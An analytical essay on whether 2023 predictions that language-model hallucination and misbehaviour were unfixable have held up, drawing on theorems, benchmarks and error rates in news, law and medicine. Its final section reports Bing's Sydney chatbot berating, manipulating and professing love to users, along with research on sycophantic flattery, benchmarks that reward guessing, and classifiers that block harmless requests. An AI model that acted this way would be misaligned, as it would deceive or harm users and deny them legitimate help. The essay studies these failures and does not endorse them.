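The chance of recovery also varies with the mistake. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) planted errors in a model's written working. It expected the model to recover most often from a miscopied number, because the correct one was still in the text, and least often from a wrong result that a later step had already used. Outside evidence, such as the error message from a crashed program, should raise *r*. If the model never learned someone's birthday, though, *r* is close to zero, since rereading its own text will not supply the date.

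### Accuracy and length in practice

On some tasks, writing more before answering makes a model more accurate, whereas LeCun's formula implies it should make the model less accurate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to reply with only the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Spelling helped because the models receive the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as letters. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, but the extra tokens clearly helped.

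Longer tasks are still harder for AI agents. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measured a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The length at which the best agents succeeded half the time had doubled about every 207 days. The length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter, but it had doubled at a similar rate, about every 204 days. METR also compared failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with those of a later model. It found that the later model was much better at adapting to its mistakes, while the older one tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked.

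In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that these results fit a constant risk of failure per minute of human work, which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If so, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of its half-life, but in METR's figures it is shorter than that.

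By 2026 Ord had changed his mind and concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes the retraction and argues that the curve cannot support the new conclusion either. Tasks that each have a constant risk can together produce the same curve if some are harder than others, just as the easy and hard questions did above. To test what happens within a task, Zhao gave two open reasoning models a shorter and a longer version of a task with the same opening steps. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the shared steps when the task had twice as many steps. Errors from earlier steps cannot fully explain this, because both versions began in the same place. Longer lists of items in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect.

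LeCun was therefore right that a given model does worse on longer work, but this does not show that language models are "doomed". When an agent's half-life doubles, its *e* has in effect halved, and the formula allows it to halve again. LeCun accepted that training could reduce *e*. To show that the length of useful work has a limit, he needed to explain why *e* must stay above some level, and he did not.

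### Facts that appear only once

A model cannot correct itself about a fact it has never learned. Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied this case in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, posted that November, three months after Bender's "This isn't fixable" appeared. They considered "arbitrary" facts, which no rule could predict, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday.

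The theorem assumes ideal training data, in which everything is true and each document contains at most one arbitrary fact. It also assumes that false statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones, and that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. The model must also be calibrated, which here means that the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, that same frequency in real text. Training on next-token prediction pushes a model towards calibration.

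What limits the model is the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. Alan Turing devised the method of using this share to estimate how much of the next batch of data will be new. If 20% of the meal reports in the training data appear once, about 20% of future meal reports will be ones the model has never seen. A calibrated model has to spend about 20% of its own meal reports on unseen statements. It can't tell which of them are true, and nearly all of them are false. With a probability of at least 99%, the bound is

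hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of training documents. For a million documents the last term is 0.007. The third term is also tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. *Innovation* (2026) points out that it stays tiny only if the unseen facts are about equally probable. Without that condition, the error term grows with the training data and the bound eventually says nothing.

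Kalai and Vempala also constructed a calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the share of facts that appear only once in its training data, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum in general. The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it does not apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. It also hardly applies to books and articles, because catalogues, reviews and bibliographies mention a published work many times. The theorem therefore does not predict errors like Bard's invented book on inflation. Kalai and Vempala suggested that limited model capacity might explain invented references.

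They also wrote that their result should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". Training after the prediction stage can lower the hallucination rate, but it makes the model less well calibrated. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before that training and less so after it. Looking facts up in a database also helps, even if the database contains only the training data. The 2023 theorem does not deal with abstention, because it includes no questions and no option to say "I don't know".

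### A truth chosen to contradict the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved a broader result, though a weaker one for practical purposes. They treated a language model as any computer program that takes in a string and always returns one. They assumed that each question has a single correct answer, and counted a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

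The proof uses diagonalization, a technique that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinities are larger than others. List all the models in a row and all the questions in a column. Then choose the correct answer to the first question so that it differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second so that it differs from the second model's, and so on. With three models and three yes-or-no questions it looks like this:

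| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **yes** | no | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | **no** | no | yes |
| 3 | no | no | **yes** | no |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once. If there are endlessly many questions, a stronger version of the theorem shows that every model is wrong infinitely often. A further theorem covers any single model by treating it as a list of one. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives a more vivid example of the same self-reference, in which a model is asked for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate.

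The proof by Xu and colleagues takes the models as given and then constructs a set of correct answers that contradicts them. It shows that every model fails to match some possible set of correct answers, but not that the model is wrong about birthdays, telescopes or anything else people ask. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, and they name real problems that no program can always solve, such as whether one statement follows from another in first-order logic. They also count running out of time as hallucination, which is not what people were generally complaining about in 2023. By their definition, a model hallucinates if it runs out of time while listing every string of a given length, a task that takes exponentially many steps.

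A model can also be wrong on infinitely many questions and still be wrong very rarely. A model that fails on every question longer than 100,000 words fails on infinitely many questions, but most users would never notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), a reply to such proofs, makes this point in its title.

A model can avoid the theorem by abstaining only if it refuses every question from outside its training data. Xu and colleagues allow a model to refuse any number of questions, but once it answers one of these, the construction can be used against that answer. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* is stricter and treats refusal as a failure to complete the task. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem about single models does not apply to a system that consults a database or search engine, because the system then gets information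 about the truth from outside its training examples. They consider it an open question how well this works at scale.

### Tests that pay for guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, returned to the problem in 2025 with questions and abstention included. They began with a simpler task than writing, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this after a fashion, by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. They proved that

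error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − miscalibration

A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the second term is small, and nobody can judge a birthday they have never come across. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model after next-token training alone should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time, and Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce words one at a time.

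"Why Language Models Hallucinate" states that "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have had no training beyond next-token prediction. It is easy to build a system that never hallucinates from a table of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. Such a system would make a poor general assistant, but it shows that a program can answer some questions without making things up.

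Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist in finished chatbots because of how the models are tested. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an abstention. Under that rule, a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Even a random guess at a birthday, which is right once in 365 times, scores better on average than abstaining. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

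Their proposed scoring rule makes a poor guess costly. The instructions name a confidence level *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Someone who is right with probability *p* can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

by answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, and at 0.9 it costs 9. At 0.75 it costs 3 (the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3), so a person who is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one who is 30% sure expects to lose 1.8. Some national exams, such as India's entrance tests for engineering, have used penalties of this kind.

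The proof shows what an ideal test-taker would do. Changing the popular benchmarks might plausibly give developers more honest models, but that depends on training and company incentives, so no theorem can settle it. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model graded this way still does better by guessing when a search finds nothing. Search also doesn't help when a model miscounts letters.

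### Three meanings of "inevitable"

| Argument | What it makes inevitable | Under what conditions | Does abstention avoid it? | Does lookup avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Failure of nearly all answers beyond some length | *e* stays fixed and no mistake is ever corrected | Only by keeping answers short | Partly, by lowering *e* |
| Kalai and Vempala | A minimum error rate on facts seen once | Calibrated model, facts that follow no rule | Not covered | Yes |
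| Xu and colleagues | Some errors, of unknown frequency | Any program, with the truth chosen afterwards | Only if it never answers an unseen question | The theorem no longer applies |
| Kalai and colleagues | A minimum error rate before further training | Base model, little miscalibration | Yes, but most tests penalise it | Not when the search fails |

Only LeCun's argument would make language models unusable for long factual work, and it depends on the two conditions in its row, which he did not establish. The theorems don't support his view that token-by-token writing is to blame. Kalai and Vempala note that any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-token predictions, so writing token by token makes no statistical difference. Xu and colleagues' proof covers every computer program, including the kind of system LeCun wants to build in place of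 language models, so if diagonalization rules out a factual language model, it also rules out his alternative.

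## How often models state falsehoods

When Bender told the Associated Press that hallucination "isn't fixable", she gave no error rate, and the later theorems don't establish one for the chatbots people use. Her claim could be true of a model that is wrong in half its answers or one that is wrong once in a thousand. Researchers have measured the rate many times since 2022, but rarely with the same method, so their figures need careful comparison.

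### What the skeptics said about facts

Bender said in O'Brien's August 2023 article that language models "only ever make things up", so when their text is correct, "that is by chance". She expected that if developers tuned the models to be right more often, the remaining failures would involve obscure matters, where readers would find them harder to notice.

Headlines became more definite over that summer, from "worry" in the Washington Post in May to "never" in TechRadar in August. The Post's article was partly about work by Du and his colleagues at MIT, who made a chatbot's final answer more accurate by having several copies answer the same question and then debate their answers. De Vynck still called making things up a "major fatal flaw" of ChatGPT, Bing and Bard. Lazzaro (2023) repeated Bender's remark in Fortune a week after the Associated Press published it. Axios' *Why AI is still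 making things up* (2025) cited researchers who thought the problem would never be fully fixed, and blamed AI companies for putting speed and scale first.

These statements conflate the claim that some errors will always remain with the claim that there will always be too many for the uses companies had in mind. Whether the second is true depends on the use, since a marketing team can throw away a bad idea but one invented court case can ruin a legal brief. Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist in Delhi who had AI systems invent South Asian recipes, told Altman that hallucinations might still be acceptable in ChatGPT but became "a serious problem" in a recipe.

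### The baseline of 2023

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked chatbots to write biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages. They split each biography into single claims, such as a birthplace or a job, and paid people to check each one against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's claims, 42% of those by the related model InstructGPT, and 71% of those by Perplexity, a chatbot that searched the web before answering. The supported share of ChatGPT's claims fell from about 80% for the most famous people to about 16% for the most obscure. Some unsupported claims may have been true but missing from Wikipedia, so the share of false claims may have been somewhat lower than these figures suggest.

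Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and Errors in the Bibliographic Citations Generated by ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT write 84 short papers on 42 topics and looked up all 636 references. The cited work did not exist in 55% of references from GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version, and 18% of those from GPT-4. Of the references to real works, 43% from GPT-3.5 and 24% from GPT-4 contained substantive errors, such as a wrong date or page number. Overall, about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's cited real works without substantive errors.

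OpenAI had released both models before Bender spoke, so paying customers already had a chatbot that invented a third as many references as the free one. Nearly one in five of the works the paid chatbot cited still did not exist, which is too many for an acceptable bibliography.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

In January 2023 Marcus told the podcast host Ezra Klein that asking ChatGPT to say only true things would not work, because it "cannot constrain itself" to them. The next day Nate Labenz, an AI commentator, replied in a long Twitter thread that Marcus's knowledge of language models was two generations out of date. Marcus returned to the dispute in late 2024 with a new example. Someone had asked ChatGPT for a negative review of the film *Wicked*, and it invented one, then made up an embarrassing episode in a real critic's career. Marcus thought a trustworthy system that had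 not seen the film would have declined.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures roughly what he was asking for. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built the test to check both what a model knows and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, taken from academic and industry sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so declining neither raises nor lowers it. This is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with the confidence level set at 0.5.

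In the first results, from November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 13. Later leaders included Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 33, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 44. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 still scored 67 on the harder set, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

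The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which journalists quote more often than the net score and frequently misread. It is

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly. If a model answers 70% of all questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%, it is wrong on 59% of the remaining 30%, or about 18% of all questions.

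Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, described Google's model as hallucinating 4.2% of the time. Voss also listed it among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly, so it missed at most 55%. Applying the 4.2% rate to those misses puts its wrong answers at no more than 2.3% of all questions (0.042 × 0.55). Of its answers that were plainly right or plainly wrong, at least 95% were right.

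Learning more can make the rate worse. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 10 out of the 40 it did not get right, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, its rate doubles to 50%, although it makes no more mistakes. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. At one point in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the company's list, 1%. It has only about a billion parameters, which is too few to hold many facts.

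The share of all questions answered wrongly is easier to interpret. It follows from any two of the other figures:

| Model | When | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Spring 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | Spring 2026 | 55% | 50% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% |
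| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Late 2026, harder questions | 79% | 57% | 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort (Google) | November 2026, harder questions | at least 45% | 4% | at most 2.3% |

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had about the same amount of knowledge, but GPT-5.5 gave far more wrong answers because it seldom declined to answer. The Decoder reported the difference that spring and put Claude Opus 4.7's hallucination rate at 36%, lower than either model's.

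The gap between companies was still wide in the autumn. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. Effort is how much working a model may write before it answers. In October, Artificial Analysis had measured 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives Carbon a rate of 4% at medium effort, so Carbon guessed more often when it was allowed to write more working.

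These are all large language models, but their rates of wrong guessing differ by a factor of nearly 15. If guessing were a fixed property of the design, the rates should be closer together. Companies can also change the rate quickly. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its share of correct answers was 4 percentage points higher (Artificial Analysis, September 2026). A model can also be cautious without extended reasoning. With its reasoning switched off, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 25% in an early round of results.

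Companies now have a reason to reduce guessing, at least on this test, because *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the share of correct answers 10% of the weight in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking and avoiding hallucination another 5%.

The scores do not seem to depend on models having seen the questions. The company publishes some questions and keeps the rest private, and when it compared 86 models on the two sets, the average net scores differed by 0.2 points. However, the questions are difficult, and the test measures what a model has stored rather than what it can look up. The risk of a false answer is much lower for an easy question, such as what the capital of Peru is. Voronoi, a data graphics site, nonetheless presented an earlier set of these results as what users encounter in real use.

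### With a search engine

Search lowers the error rate if the model has enough knowledge to choose the right search terms. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP, which in AI stands for Model Context Protocol. A model without that knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

OpenAI reran the biography prompts from *FActScore* in August 2025 for its *GPT-5 System Card*. With web browsing and extended reasoning, about 1% of GPT-5's claims were wrong, compared with the 29% of claims in Perplexity's 2023 biographies that Wikipedia did not support. Some of the difference comes from the grading, because OpenAI used another model with web access as the judge, and it could find support for claims outside Wikipedia. But the change of judge is unlikely to account for most of the drop.

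The same document reports error rates in ordinary use. OpenAI took prompts representative of what people type into ChatGPT, let the models browse, and counted the answers with at least one major factual error. GPT-5 made such an error in 4.8% of its answers when it reasoned first, compared with 22% for o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model.

An answer can contain dozens of claims, so when 4.8% of answers contain a major error, the error rate per claim is much lower. Someone who asks ten questions a day would receive a major error about every other day.

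### News

Chatbots do worse on current events, where the facts are new and sources disagree. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers to news questions. Voronoi describes this as the share of cases in which AI assistants misrepresented the news, but it includes significant problems of any kind. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and marked about 3,000 answers. The most common problem was poor sourcing, such as a missing or misleading attribution, in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%.

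The 20% is the figure to compare with other error rates, and it is high for assistants that could search the web. However, on the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell to 37%, from 51% in a test published that February.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found the opposite trend in a different test. Each August it put false claims from the news to ten leading chatbots, sometimes as neutral questions and sometimes in the words of someone trying to spread the claim:

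| Chatbot's response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Corrected it | 51% | 65% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |

NewsGuard announced that the rate of false information had nearly doubled. Part of the rise came from chatbots no longer refusing to answer, which gave them more chances to be right as well as wrong. Among the questions they did answer, the share of false replies rose from 26% to 35%, a smaller but still real deterioration. Over that year companies had connected their chatbots to live web search, and NewsGuard blamed the unreliable sites that the searches brought in.

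### Courts

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. Loeffler mentioned the case as a warning to newsrooms. According to Voss, by June 2026 a public tracker listed 1,598 American court cases with citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, the court sanctioned lawyers more than $110,000 for submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations.

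The number of cases depends on how many lawyers and self-represented litigants use AI, how often it invents a case, how many of them fail to check, and how often a judge or an opponent notices, so an eightfold rise does not mean that the models invent citations eight times as often. If ten times as many people used chatbots for legal research, and the chatbots invented cases a third as often, the number of bad filings would more than triple if nothing else changed. In the 2023 figures, GPT-4 invented references about a third as often as GPT-3.5.

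The tracker cannot be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many court filings involve AI. Its count of 1,598 is a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of cases American courts receive each year, but it excludes invented citations that nobody caught. The figures show that people still file work they have not checked, and that some tools in use still invent cases.

### Medicine

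O'Brien wrote that it remained to be seen whether chatbots would ever be good enough to "safely dole out medical advice". A widely reported study by Ayers and colleagues (2023) had already compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 questions from a Reddit forum with the answers doctors had posted there. Health professionals who were not told who had written each answer rated 78% of ChatGPT's as good or very good, against 22% of the doctors'. But the raters did not check the answers for accuracy, and the doctors were volunteers writing short replies in their spare time.

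*First, Do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) tested 31 language models for harmful medical advice, using 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had consulted a specialist. Experts judged how harmful each possible course of action would be. The worst model gave severely harmful advice in about 22% of cases. The best scored 9.7 points higher on safety than generalist doctors who worked through the same cases. About three-quarters of the models' errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test, which a count of false statements would not include.

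People may not get the right answer from a model even when the model can produce it on its own. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical situations and were asked what was wrong and what to do. The models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a group who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Participants often left out important symptoms or did not act on a correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing information.

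### The verdicts

The narrow reading again means a 2023-style chatbot, and the broad reading any system built around an autoregressive language model.

| Claim | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, January 2023: ChatGPT cannot keep to true statements | Held so far | Partly right |
| LeCun, February 2023: autoregressive models cannot be factual | Held so far | Partly right |
| De Vynck, May 2023: the problem is inherent to language models | Held so far | Partly right |
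| Bender, August 2023: some failures will always remain | Held so far | Held so far |
| Bender: the technology does not match its proposed uses | Held so far | Partly right |
| Bender: correct text is correct "by chance" | Too vague to score | Too vague to score |
| Bender: the remaining errors will be obscure and hard to notice | Held so far | Held so far |
| Loeffler, August 2023: hallucinations "can't be permanently fixed" | Held so far | Held so far |

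The best models of late 2026 still gave some wrong answers, so Loeffler's and Bender's claims that some failures will remain hold. Loeffler also expected hallucinations to diminish, and they did.

LeCun's standard is a careful person with good reference works. Gemini 4 Carbon probably meets it on short questions. It was wrong on at most 2.3% of a set of specialist questions without looking anything up, although it left many unanswered and no people took the same test for comparison. The record is worse on longer answers. GPT-5 made major errors in 4.8% of answers, which might be tolerable in a hurried colleague, but a careful journalist would not make major errors in 20% of news summaries, the rate in the broadcasters' test. Both figures date from 2025, and a new round of that test could move this verdict towards "refuted".

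Marcus's claim gets the same verdict for a similar reason. Every model still states some falsehoods, but some now decline to answer most of the questions they would otherwise get wrong, which he had said ChatGPT could not do. In late 2024 he wrote that on factuality "we are still pretty much where we were" at ChatGPT's release, though he granted in the same post that hallucinations might have declined. His assessment was too harsh, since GPT-4 was already inventing far fewer references in 2023.

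De Vynck was right to call the problem "inherent" if that means it comes from next-token training. Kalai and colleagues later proved that such training produces guessing in models that have had no other training. But if "inherent" means that developers can do little about the problem, the range of rates among the models of autumn 2026, from 4% to 59%, is evidence against it.

If Bender's remark about chance meant that a model's correct answers are lucky, the evidence refutes it, since someone guessing would not answer 95% of specialist questions correctly and decline the rest. She may instead have meant that a program choosing plausible words does not aim at truth, even when what it says is true. Error rates cannot test that claim, and her other remarks in the article do not make clear which she meant.

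Her claim that the models don't suit their proposed uses holds up better for some uses than others. Medicine is the clearest case against it, because the best models gave safer advice than generalist doctors in Wu's comparison. Legal research partly supports it, because lawyers can use the tools only if they check each citation. News was the weakest use in the 2025 tests.

She was most perceptive about where errors would occur. In 2023, ChatGPT's claims about obscure people were wrong far more often than its claims about famous ones, and the questions models still miss in 2026 are specialist ones. The lawyers who filed the invented court cases didn't catch them because the cases had plausible names, courts and dates.

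## Whether chatbots learned good manners

In a post on 13 February 2023, LeCun claimed that autoregressive models could not be made factual, non-toxic or controllable. A chatbot can get every fact right and still insult the person who asked. Good manners here means that a chatbot doesn't abuse or threaten people, help anyone do harm, flatter, or refuse reasonable requests. Without the last condition, a chatbot that refused everything would pass.

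### Sydney

On the day LeCun posted, screenshots of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot were going around Twitter. A user had asked where *Avatar 2* was showing nearby. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft is limiting Bing AI's responses so things don't get too weird*, the chatbot argued that it was still 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus and wrote "You have not been a good user". In another exchange, which Prakash (2023) took from the Washington Post, it wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after learning that the user was a journalist.

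The best-known conversation lasted two hours. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) reports that the new Bing declared its love for Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist who had praised it a week earlier. The chatbot also wrote that its name was Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name. Roose had provoked some of this by asking about a hidden "shadow self", but he had not asked for the romance. Microsoft had some warning, because a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had rattled users months before the launch. The title of Mollman (2023), *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, quotes that chatbot.

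Microsoft published its explanation the night before Roose's column, according to GeekWire. In *The new Bing & Edge*, the company wrote that chats of 15 or more questions could become repetitive or drift from the tone it had designed. It said long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. The company expected that most people would never see this, and 71% of users' ratings of Bing's answers were positive. The explanation fits Roose's two-hour conversation well, but it does not fit the *Avatar* exchange, which TechSpot noted had turned bizarre in fewer than five turns.

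Microsoft then limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, according to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*. Within a week it raised the limits to six turns and 60 chats, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*, and it kept raising them over the following months. Microsoft also let users choose a precise, balanced or creative tone. For a while the chatbot ended any conversation that mentioned "feelings" or "Sydney", according to a Bloomberg report in South China Morning Post's *Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings*. These changes restricted conversations but didn't show whether the underlying model had improved.

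Some commentators thought Microsoft had repeated an old mistake. AI Business' *Microsoft Curbs Bing AI Chatbot After Weird Behavior* compared Sydney with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages on Twitter within days of its release in 2016. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *NYT’s Kevin Roose receives disturbing chat from Bing ChatGPT; Microsoft announces changes* (2023) quotes Roose as saying that he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with such models. He worried instead that they would learn to influence people and sometimes persuade them to do harmful things.

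### Did training only hide the problem?

LeCun's formula for compounding errors, applied to manners, implies that a chatbot will misbehave in any long enough conversation. In his 2024 slides, he also blamed misbehavior on language models mimicking behavior from their training data, and wrote that a safe system has to be safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". The system he prefers plans several steps ahead and picks the plan with the lowest penalty. Fixed "guardrail" terms raise the penalty for any plan that breaks a rule. A rule against crossing a red light is easy to write this way, but a rule against cruelty or flattery would require someone to turn the judgement into a number first. They would most likely do this by learning the number from people's ratings, and it would then have the same faults as the reward models behind ChatGPT.

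In December 2022 the Twitter user TetraspaceWest made a similar point with a drawing. It showed GPT-3 as a shoggoth, a many-eyed monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and the version trained on human feedback as the same monster with a small smiley-face mask. Many people in AI adopted it as a joke about their own work. The drawing is too vague to score as a claim because it suggests no test that could prove it wrong.

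Yotam Wolf and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in April 2023, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treated a model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one. Training reduces the weight of the bad writer without bringing it to zero. As a conversation goes on, every line that the bad writer would have been more likely to produce shifts the odds:

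odds of bad behavior after the text = odds before × (probability of the text from the bad writer ÷ probability from the good writer)

Suppose the odds of a bad writer rather than a good one start at one in a million, and the bad writer is ten times as likely to produce each line. After six such lines, the odds are even. If more training cuts the starting odds to one in a billion, reaching even odds takes only three more lines. This describes the drifting tone of Microsoft's chatbot well and explains why a limit on turns helped.

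In the mixture, each polite reply also raises the odds of the good writer, so a model that answers rudeness calmly pulls the conversation back. The mathematics doesn't establish how small the starting odds can get or how often ordinary conversations contain such lines. The result therefore shows that this kind of training doesn't guarantee good behavior, which is a weaker claim than that it only hides bad behavior.

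Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull made the broadest claim in their essay of 8 March 2023, which called ChatGPT and similar programs "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint". They argued that such programs either say too much, endorsing unethical choices along with ethical ones, or say too little and commit to nothing. Refusal rates can test this, because a model that says too much helps with harmful requests and one that says too little refuses harmless ones.

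### How developers shaped conduct

The most direct method is to remove abusive text from the training data. CSET's *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a primer from a Georgetown University research centre, lists this among the common techniques. But a model trained on little abusive text is also worse at recognising it.

Chatbots' good manners come mostly from training on human feedback, which makes abuse rare because people rate abusive replies badly. But people also like hearing that they are right. In October 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that human raters, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one.

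Anthropic had published an alternative, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. Developers write a list of principles, and the model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own answers. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Then a model, instead of a person, compares answers using the same principles, and the developers train on those comparisons. This spares people from reading a lot of vile text, and anyone can read the principles. Principles still conflict, however, and the method relies on a model's interpretation of words like "harmful".

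Classifiers are separate programs that read the user's message or the model's answer and block what they classify as dangerous. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed some questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) admitted that these safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Such errors are hard to avoid when dangerous requests are rare. If 1,000 of every million requests are dangerous, a classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will stop 950 dangerous requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

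Companies also publish rules for their models. OpenAI first published its rules, the Model Spec, in 2024. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI's goals were to make models useful, prevent serious harm, and protect the company from legal and reputational damage (OpenAI, 2025). Under its chain of command, OpenAI's instructions override those of developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions override users'. OpenAI says it does not want a model to choose which instructions to obey based on the model's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be judging morality for everyone.

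On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty, human agency and care. The company said in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that under the new text, models must not tell people what they think those people want to hear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the old and new versions line by line, quotes a passage in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) on users who might regret sending an angry email. The model may mention the possible regret, but must not treat its guess about what users will think later as a decision they have made.

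He found the new Spec close to the old one, with the strictest prohibitions unchanged, but regretted that OpenAI had deleted the sections on loving humanity and being curious, as if they were matters of style. He also complained that many of the new examples had obvious answers and so gave no guidance on hard cases. More fundamentally, writing a rule does not make a model follow it. Constantin reported OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

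### From 2023 to the system cards of 2026

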